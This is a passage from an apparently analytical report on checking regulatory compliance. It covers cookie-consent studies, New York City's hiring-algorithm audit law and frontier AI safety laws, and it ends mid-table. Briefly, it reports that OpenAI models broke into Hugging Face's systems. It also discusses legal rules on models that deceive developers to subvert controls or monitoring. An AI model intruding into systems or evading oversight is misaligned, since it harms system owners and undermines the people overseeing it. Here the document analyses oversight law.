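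A yes-or-no measure of fines is crude, though, because it treats Hungary's €25,000 the same as France's €645 million. Nouwens and colleagues warn that their result does not prove that fines are ineffective, because a fine's size, timing and publicity probably all matter. The amounts are also unreliable. Dimova's team found its cases by searching for the word "cookie", and the €225 million it lists for Ireland exactly matches a 2021 fine on WhatsApp, which CMS classifies as a failure to inform users.

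The two teams also measured the effect of guidance on different scales. A notice either passes or fails Nouwens's test, and 15% pass, so the variance between individual notices is 0.15 × 0.85. The national compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. Dividing the variance between countries by the variance between notices gives

$$\frac{0.059^2}{0.15 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.0035}{0.1275} \approx 2.7\%.$$

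Only about 3% of the variation lies between countries, so no national policy could explain more than that. Guidance alone explained 0.8% of the variation in Nouwens's data, nearly a third of the possible maximum. Dimova's correlation of 0.62 means that guidance explains 38% of the variation between countries (0.62 squared). The two results are therefore close when both are expressed as shares of the variation between countries.

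The 2.8 percentage points also look larger when compared with the starting level. In Nouwens's model, a very popular site that does not use a consent platform has a 2.6% chance of complying in a country with neither guidance nor fines, and guidance roughly doubles that chance.

The evidence in both studies is weaker than it looks. Nouwens's regression treats about 270,000 addresses as separate tests of national policy, but they cover only 31 countries, too few to rule out a moderate effect of fines. Treating the addresses as separate tests also makes the effect of guidance look more certain than it is. Dimova's correlation with cases is based on 23 countries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.71. Some of the national rates are based on as few as 50 sites.

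Dimova's team had six years of data, but its correlation uses little of it. The figure of 0.42 matches the national rates for September 2024 alone. It is a snapshot, like Nouwens's, so it does not show whether compliance rose after a country's authority became more active.

Other differences between countries could produce the same pattern. A country whose people care a lot about privacy may have both a busy authority and careful companies. The correlation could also hide part of the effect of enforcement, because countries with more violators should have more cases, as in the example of countries A and B, and this would make active authorities look ineffective. Activity in other countries may also influence a country's sites. Dimova's team suggests this happened in Slovakia, where 43% of sites had a reject option in 2024 even though GDPRhub has no Slovak cookie cases and the team found no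 Slovak guidance.

Nouwens's regression may also understate the effect of guidance, because it compares sites that use the same consent platform. For example, 54% of notices from tarteaucitron, a free platform popular in France, were minimally compliant. If French guidance persuaded a site to switch to tarteaucitron, the regression would attribute the resulting improvement to the platform rather than to the guidance.

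The teams also disagree about the platforms. Nouwens and colleagues call them influential and want regulators to target them. Dimova and colleagues conclude that site owners have driven most of the improvement, because compliance rose similarly on sites with and without a platform, and because no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant notice. Both can be right, since platforms can differ greatly in any given year while all their notices improve for some other reason. It is also unclear how much the platforms themselves cause these differences, since owners who want to comply may choose a platform with more compliant notices to begin with.

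Dimova's paper attributes much of the improvement in France to fines from the French authority, CNIL. Vincent Toubiana, a co-author, works at CNIL, which is a reason to check the claim carefully. Part of it is easy to check because the team published the national figures.

### Before and after two campaigns

Comparing the same sites before and after a particular enforcement action avoids some of these problems. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator CNIL fined Google and Facebook because their cookie notices had an accept button but no reject button on the same screen. Google announced a new design in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU. Facebook made similar changes outside France. The fines changed the conduct of both companies.

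Other sites seem to have followed. In Dimova's French sample, the number of sites with a reject option had grown by 16% by March 2022, and a further 22% of sites became compliant by September. These percentages probably represent at most about two dozen sites, because the software consistently found a notice on only 81 French sites.

The timing suggests that fines had an effect that guidance alone did not. CNIL published recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow them, but neither step produced a similar rise. Across countries, however, guidance is more strongly linked with compliance than fines are. Perhaps companies take guidance seriously only after seeing a fine, and fines work better when guidance has told companies what to change.

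Compliance also rose elsewhere in 2022, including in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Google's new design may have set an example across Europe, in which case the French fines also had an effect outside France. Or something else may have improved notices everywhere, and the French sites would have changed without the fines. Google changed its notice throughout the EU, so no European country was left unaffected to serve as a comparison. Compliance rose again, by slightly more, between December 2023 and September 2024, but no comparable fine preceded that rise. Dimova's team mentions new EDPB guidelines as a possible cause.

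noyb's campaign is the other case. In May 2021 it contacted the owners of more than 500 sites that used OneTrust, before making any formal complaint. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. But noyb then filed 422 formal complaints, which means that fewer than one in five sites can have satisfied it. The 42% probably refers to individual faults, some of them on sites that left others in place. noyb also judged the fixes itself.

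The archived pages provide a separate check. Among sites with a OneTrust notice, the share with a reject option rose from 33.3% in March 2021 to 47.5% in December 2022, by which time noyb had sent a second round of complaints. Dimova's team argues that pressure on site owners caused the rise, since noyb wrote to them and not to OneTrust. But some of the rise must be part of the general improvement in 2022, and OneTrust was gaining customers quickly, so the later figure includes many sites that were not in the earlier one.

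A regulator could get much better evidence with little extra work. If it planned to write to several hundred sites that a crawler had flagged, it could randomly choose half to contact first, then crawl all of them again before writing to the rest. The general trend would affect both halves equally, so a clear difference between them would show the letters' effect. The result would be an underestimate if owners in the second half had heard about the letters and fixed their notices early.

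## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and the problem of who is covered

Since July 2023, New York City has regulated the software employers use to rank job applicants. It was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The study tried to measure compliance with the law but failed because the researchers could not see which employers used such software, and so could not tell which ones had to comply. Cookie studies seldom had this problem, because a researcher who crawls websites can usually tell whether a site needs consent from the tracking cookies it sends to her browser.

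### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

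The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview and the most successful group's interview rate is 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8. American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no particular action in response to the audit's results, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

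The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The department that enforces the law defined this narrowly in the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

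Suppose the Ghent bookshop opens a branch in Manhattan and buys software that scores CVs. The law applies if the score counts for 40% of the decision and the interview and references for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 30% and the interview for 40%. The software and the scores are the same in both cases, and the shop's website need not show which weights it uses.

### Searching 391 employers' websites

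Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. After an hour's training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, each student first checked one employer, which a second student also checked, and then three more. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

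The researchers told the students to save anything that might be relevant, then checked it themselves. Only 31% of the documents that students marked as possible audit reports were audit reports. To find reports the students missed, the team asked Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, to email the employers twice. Twenty-six employers replied, and their replies led to two more reports.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
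|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Even these low figures may be too high for employers in general. The team drew its sample from a list of 511 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. It had also added 14 employers whose reports it found in a pilot search. A random draw of 391 from the list would include about 11 of those 14, so more than half of the 18 reports may come from employers already known to have published one. Without those 11, the rate would be about 2%. Some of them may have been on the list anyway as Cornell recruiters, so adding the pilot employers probably raised the rate by less than this suggests.

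### A rate without a denominator

An employer without a report has not necessarily broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven situations in which a searcher would find no report or no notice. The right-hand column shows how the law and the city's rules apply to each.

| The employer's situation | Breach? |
|---|---|
| Uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| Uses a tool but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
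| Uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| Uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| Uses a covered tool and keeps the audit private | Yes |
| Notifies candidates by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| Has published the documents where searchers did not find them | Possibly, since they must be easy to find |

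The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done. An investigator can count the employers that have published an audit, but she cannot tell how many of the others were required to publish one.

The 14 reports from employers advertising jobs in the city are therefore compatible with any compliance rate from 5%, if all 267 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Of the 26 employers that replied to the email survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, one said it avoided such tools for jobs in the city, and two supplied an audit. If the same share of all 267 employers, two in 26, were covered, the total would be about 21 and the compliance rate roughly two-thirds. But that calculation relies on employers' own judgment of whether the law applies, which is what needs checking, and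 employers with something to hide were probably less likely to reply.

The numerator is uncertain too. One employer published an audit but said in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. If the employer was right, its audit is not evidence that a covered employer complied.

Of the 13 employers that acknowledged using a covered tool by posting a notice, 11 (85%) also had an audit report. But the sample is very small, and employers that announce their use of a tool are probably more careful than those that don't. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected and analysed published audits on a larger scale. A larger collection helps in judging the audits' quality, but it cannot show how many audits are missing.

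### Which audits employers publish

The published audits may also make the tools look better than they are. Several employers had posted the same report as their software supplier, so only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law or studied it, and heard a different account. As Wright and colleagues report, some auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to publish it. Wright's team also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

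The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors were talking about tools and the 386 figures are ratios, about 30 per report. A tool fails the four-fifths rule if even one group's ratio is below 0.8, so the nine low ratios could come from as few as one of the 13 reports or as many as nine. The auditors' statements about unpublished reports are better evidence of selective publication, although they come from a few interviews.

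Employers have a reason to be selective about publishing audits. A low ratio is not illegal under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a lawsuit can cost much more. The fines could be higher for an employer with many applicants, because the law treats a missing notice as a separate violation. Even so, a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that withholding the audit is less risky than publishing it.

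Published reports can also leave out the groups that most need checking, because auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The rules also let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

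### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the most detailed summary of the review. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

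The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the city's review had a recall of about 6%. But nobody has confirmed the violations, and some companies may have had more than one.

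The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but had not used it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It also had not consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore shows how badly the city checked published audits. It does not cover employers that published none, which are the ones that a regulator with investigative powers would be best placed to examine.

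The department relied on complaints to find those employers. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The state auditors tested the complaint system by posing as members of the public and calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer. The auditors made only 12 calls, according to the blog post, so the exact failure rate is uncertain, but nine failures are enough to show that the system worked badly.

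Repairing the hotline would not be enough, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. A candidate is unlikely to know these if the employer has not told her that it uses one. The worst violations are therefore the hardest to report, and a low number of complaints is not evidence of compliance.

The department replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to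 investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors had found.

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, says that he has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and a new research division can support investigations that rely on data. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires the city to study how automated hiring tools affect employees.

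A department could subpoena an employer's hiring criteria and learn whether the law applies. Outsiders still could not tell, because the definition depends on a weighting that only the employer knows.

### Wording that outsiders could check

The wording of a duty largely determines whether anyone outside the company can check compliance. This also matters for AI safety laws, where thresholds determine which developers are covered. Wright and colleagues would define a hiring tool by its purpose, so the law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives the result. The Manhattan bookshop could no longer avoid the law by adjusting its percentages. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the new definition would remove any incentive the present one gives employers to rely less on software.

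They also want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a single public register. That would spare researchers the half-hour searches and make it harder to withdraw an unfavourable report unnoticed. City agencies already have to report their algorithmic tools each year, and the March 2026 list was the longest so far, according to City & State (2026). But that list depends on agencies reporting their own tools, and a register of employers' audits would likewise miss any employer that did not submit one.

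A duty to declare non-use would solve that problem. Every employer above a certain size that hires in the city would have to file either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. If the 267 employers in the study had this duty, and 14 filed audits and 200 filed statements, the 53 that filed nothing would be in breach. Some employers already publish such statements voluntarily, and the students sometimes mistook them for notices.

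An employer could still file a false statement, but an investigator could check it against a software supplier's customer list or what applicants see when they apply. Connecticut will make the second check easier from October 2027, when employers there must tell applicants the tool's trade name and data sources, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. That law does not require a bias audit, though, and it applies only where the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will again be the first to judge whether it covers them.

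## What frontier AI developers must do and where the evidence lies

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main safety duties come from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force. New York's RAISE Act will add more from 1 January 2027. Whether these duties apply depends mainly on how much computing power a company used to train a model. Outsiders usually cannot see that figure, just as they could not see how much weight a New York employer gave its hiring software.

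### Who has the duties

The laws set thresholds based on how many arithmetic operations computers perform during training. Article 51 of the AI Act, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

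California sets its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that the count includes later rounds of training as well as the original one. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The civil penalty also applies only to them, so a smaller developer that publishes no report on a new model breaks the law without risking that penalty.

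New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. This version adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of those in the earlier version, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The table combines these texts with the EU penalties reported in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

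| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
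| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General, and an office in the financial services department |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, equal to the maximum penalties for 600 separate violations of California's SB 53. Unlike New York City's hiring law, SB 53 has no rule that makes each day a new violation.

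An outsider can sometimes estimate whether a model crosses the threshold. A common approximation for the original training run is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's line. Developers of closed models often publish neither number, and the formula leaves out the later training that SB 53 also counts. This hardly matters for the largest developers, whose newest models are probably well above the threshold. It matters for a company near the line, which may be the only one that knows which side it is on.

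Public lists could supply part of the denominator that Wright and colleagues lacked in New York City. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish the names of those that do. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, but someone has to notice that it is missing from the list. California has no such list, but by 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify whom they cover.

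### Changes and challenges to the laws

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, such as some hiring software. It did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

The American state laws are less secure. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and made some federal broadband money depend on states' willingness to avoid AI laws that the administration considers onerous (The Next Web, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down and Congress can override it. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

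Members of Congress have drafted such overrides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft is law, and the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

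In September 2026, California passed two laws on independent auditors, which require a state register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The duties and the evidence

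Article 53 of the AI Act covers documentation for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds safety duties for those with systemic risk. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to writing and following a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks. It also commits to sending the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

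| Duty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Signatories of the Code write one for the AI Office | Large developers publish one and review it every year | Public document in California, regulator's files in the EU |
| Follow the framework | Signatories commit to it | Large developers must comply with it | Company records, and partly the behaviour of released models |
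| Report on each new model | Documentation for the AI Office on request, and for companies that build on the model | Public report no later than release | Public document, with the underlying tests in company records |
| Summarise training data | Public summary on an official template | No duty | Public document, with the data in company records |
| Evaluate and reduce severe risks | State-of-the-art evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and mitigation | Large developers describe their approach, follow it and summarise the results | Behaviour of released models, and company records |
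| Secure model weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, and do it | Company records, or a theft that outsiders may never see |
| Report serious incidents | To the AI Office "without undue delay" | To the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An event that outsiders may never see, and a confidential report |
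| Assess risks from internal use | Disputed | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Confidential summary and company records |
| Protect whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower directive | No retaliation or gagging contracts, and an anonymous channel at large developers | Contracts, company records and employees' accounts |

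Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

New York's duties are close to California's, but a few terms are stricter. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and summaries of internal risks will be due quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York law has no whistleblower section of its own.

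The right-hand column shows how little of this evidence a crawler could reach. Publication is easy to check, and so are some of the contents. An investigator can check a framework against the ten topics SB 53 lists, which include third-party testing, cybersecurity and risks from internal use. She can also check that the report on a new model gives the required details, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A summary could leave out a bad result, and the developer is allowed to redact trade secrets and security details. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so a later investigation could recover the redacted material.

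Article 55 obliges a developer to reduce systemic risks, but SB 53 contains no general duty to make a model safe. It relies on developers to keep their own promises and tell the truth about them. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. An investigator therefore has to show both that the statement was false and what the developer knew.

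Incident reports have the same weakness as the GDPR fines and complaints examined earlier. A year without reports could mean that nothing happened, that a developer overlooked an incident or that it knew of one and did not report it. The public will not be able to check individual cases, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law, but the state will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

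### What changes after the GDPR

The GDPR covers millions of organisations, so researchers could draw a sample and estimate a compliance rate. The frontier laws apply their heaviest duties to only a handful of developers. If those duties covered eight developers, one company's change of conduct would move the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the rate would give little information about the other seven. It makes more sense to check every company's compliance with every duty, which is feasible with so few companies, but undercover methods lose much of their value when each company expects scrutiny.

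The wording of the duties is a greater obstacle. The GDPR has vague terms too, but researchers mostly tested the parts they could turn into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reject button exists. Article 55 of the AI Act calls for "adequate" cybersecurity, and two competent experts could inspect the same server room and disagree about whether it complies. Precision and recall can't measure that kind of disagreement, because they compare results with an agreed correct answer and here none exists.

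Developers also write part of the standard. Suppose one company's framework commits it to an outside test before every release, and another's commits it to outside tests "where appropriate". If both companies release a model without one, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably has not. The stricter commitment creates more legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. The ten compulsory topics limit this only a little, because they specify what a framework must discuss but let the developer choose the level of protection. Compliance with a framework is therefore a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

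Outsiders can test a released AI model much as they test an app. But the developer may have used the model for months before releasing it, or may have stronger models that it never releases.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the case to argue that companies cannot assume unreleased models fall outside the AI Act.

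Several parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or when they learn that it will, and a model can pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations long before release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that a model might be covered if its internal use is essential to a product, perhaps because it writes much of the product's code.

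The main difficulty is in the definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists alongside the duties. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available on the EU market, and a company that keeps a model to itself may not have done that. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", which seems to fit an internal research model well. The word "before" could imply a later release, so that the exclusion does not cover a model the company never intends to release. But the exclusion could equally cover such a model indefinitely, because it is never placed on the market.

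The case for coverage is strongest for a model that the company later releases in the EU. The word "development" then has a clear purpose, since the risk assessment can include what happened before release. The case is weakest for a model that stays on American servers and is used only for research. A recital can help a court interpret the articles but cannot create a duty that they lack, and the courts have not yet settled the question. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first information requests to developers only on 24 August 2026.

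California avoids most of this dispute because it defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Even so, SB 53 might not require a report on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Harm from a cyberattack counts as a "critical safety incident" if it meets the law's threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. When the damage is smaller and nobody is hurt, the developer must report the event only if the model deceived the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

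### Finding a breach of a published framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. An invented example shows what checking this involves. A developer promises in its framework to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use it extensively. If the model scores 60% or more, the developer will add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a safety committee must approve the release.

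Staff throughout the company start using a new model on 3 March. The company tests it on 20 March, and it scores 64%. The committee approves the release on 2 April, and the model goes on sale with the filter on 5 April. In its public report, the company states that it tested the model before release, found that the model exceeded the threshold and added the filter.

Every statement in the report is true, but the company appears to have broken its promise, because staff had used the model for 17 days before the test. To establish this, and to rule out other breaches, an investigator would have to see:

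1. The framework in force on each date. The company has 30 days to publish a material change, so the version on its website in March may already have been out of date.
2. Records of who used the model and when. These contain the breach, and only the company has them.
3. The identity of the version tested. If training continued after 20 March, the company may have released a more capable model than the one it tested.
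4. The full test results, including failed or abandoned runs. A company that ran the test five times and reported the lowest score could stay under a threshold that the model had passed.
5. The test instructions and the effort behind them, because a model may score badly if the testers did not try hard to draw out what it can do.
6. The committee's papers and minutes, which show whether it saw the 64% and decided before the release.
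7. The filter's settings on 5 April and afterwards. Outsiders can test the filter by asking the released model dangerous questions, but a failure proves a breach only if the framework promised that the filter would stop such questions.
8. Any exceptions that managers granted, with their reasons.

Of these, the public can normally see only the framework and the filter's behaviour, and neither would reveal the early use. Even if the investigator had the access records, the company could reply that a few hundred employees trying out a model in March was not "extensive" use. SB 53 uses the same word without defining it, so the answer would depend on the framework's own definition, if it has one.

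SB 53 also doesn't set up routine inspections that would reveal these records. An employee is more likely to notice the dates, but an engineer who used the model on 3 March might know when the rollout began and not that the biological test came later. The law's special whistleblower protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

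## Checking the safety documents that developers publish

Reviewing published safety documents is the closest way of checking frontier developers to crawling websites. Anyone can download the documents without the company's permission, and a second reader can check the first reader's work. SB 53 requires large developers to publish some of them. But a crawler could click "reject" on a consent notice and record what the site did next, while a reviewer can't test a developer's behavior this way. Reviews are therefore a good way to check whether documents exist and what they contain, but a poor way to check what developers do.

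### From a duty to a score

A review begins by breaking a duty into questions with definite answers. The invented developer, for example, promised to test each model's ability to help make biological weapons before staff used the model extensively. A reviewer could ask whether the developer's framework names the test, gives the score that triggers safeguards, lists those safeguards and defines "extensive" use. Almost any document would pass if the reviewer asked only whether it "addresses testing".

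The reviewer downloads every company's documents on the same date, because companies revise them. The reviewer then has two or more people or language models score each document separately, and compares the scores. Ideally, the reviewer also shows the companies their draft scores so they can point out anything that was missed, as some New York employers did when Consumer Reports emailed them.

The share of answers on which two scorers agree can be misleading, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

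$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) applied this kind of review to Hugging Face's platform in *Studying AI Act Mentions*. They searched about 4.2 million cards (the pages on which owners describe a model, dataset or demonstration app), a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on changes to files. They covered material created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

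The search for mentions of the AI Act produced 3,332 matches, and two people sorted each into a category. They agreed on 96%, with a kappa of 0.93, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 43% by chance. They discarded 1,764 matches that were irrelevant or not in English. About 1,400 false matches came from the search term "AIA", which is also the code for a language called Arosi. Such matches are easy to sort, so they raise the agreement rate. But even if all of the roughly 133 disagreements were among the 1,568 remaining matches, the two people would still have agreed on more than 90% of those.

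Explicit mentions of the Act are therefore very rare. When owners mention it on cards, they mostly claim to comply or assign responsibility to someone else, such as the user. They seldom explain how anyone complies. Some say the Act does not apply because their model is not general-purpose.

None of this gives a compliance rate, because a developer can meet its duties without naming the Act, and many of the repositories' owners have no such duties. An owner's claim to be exempt raises the same problem as in New York, where employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law covered them.

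Checking what the documents contain is more informative. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, in which 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards and found that they usually included technical details but largely omitted safety information. Both studies used the Act's documentation standards for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those standards, and they don't bind most owners of these datasets and models, so the results show how far ordinary practice is from the standards but don't measure how many owners break the law.

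The public summary of training data would suit this method better. Even providers of open-source models have to publish one. A reviewer could check whether a provider has completed every field of the official template, but not whether it has left out a source.

Developers can also use software to check their own compliance, but the results are poor evidence for anyone else. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 public tools, eight of which are questionnaires that rely on the user's own description of the system. The researchers found that the tools often failed to check the information entered, left out important duties and gave results that could not be reproduced, and they warn of a "false sense of compliance".

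### Twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI reviewed the documents that matter most under SB 53. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of danger.

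The team scored each criterion at 0% (not mentioned), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations and suggestions for improvement. The table shows the results in the four areas, which count equally towards the total.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Total |
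|---|---|---|---|---|---|
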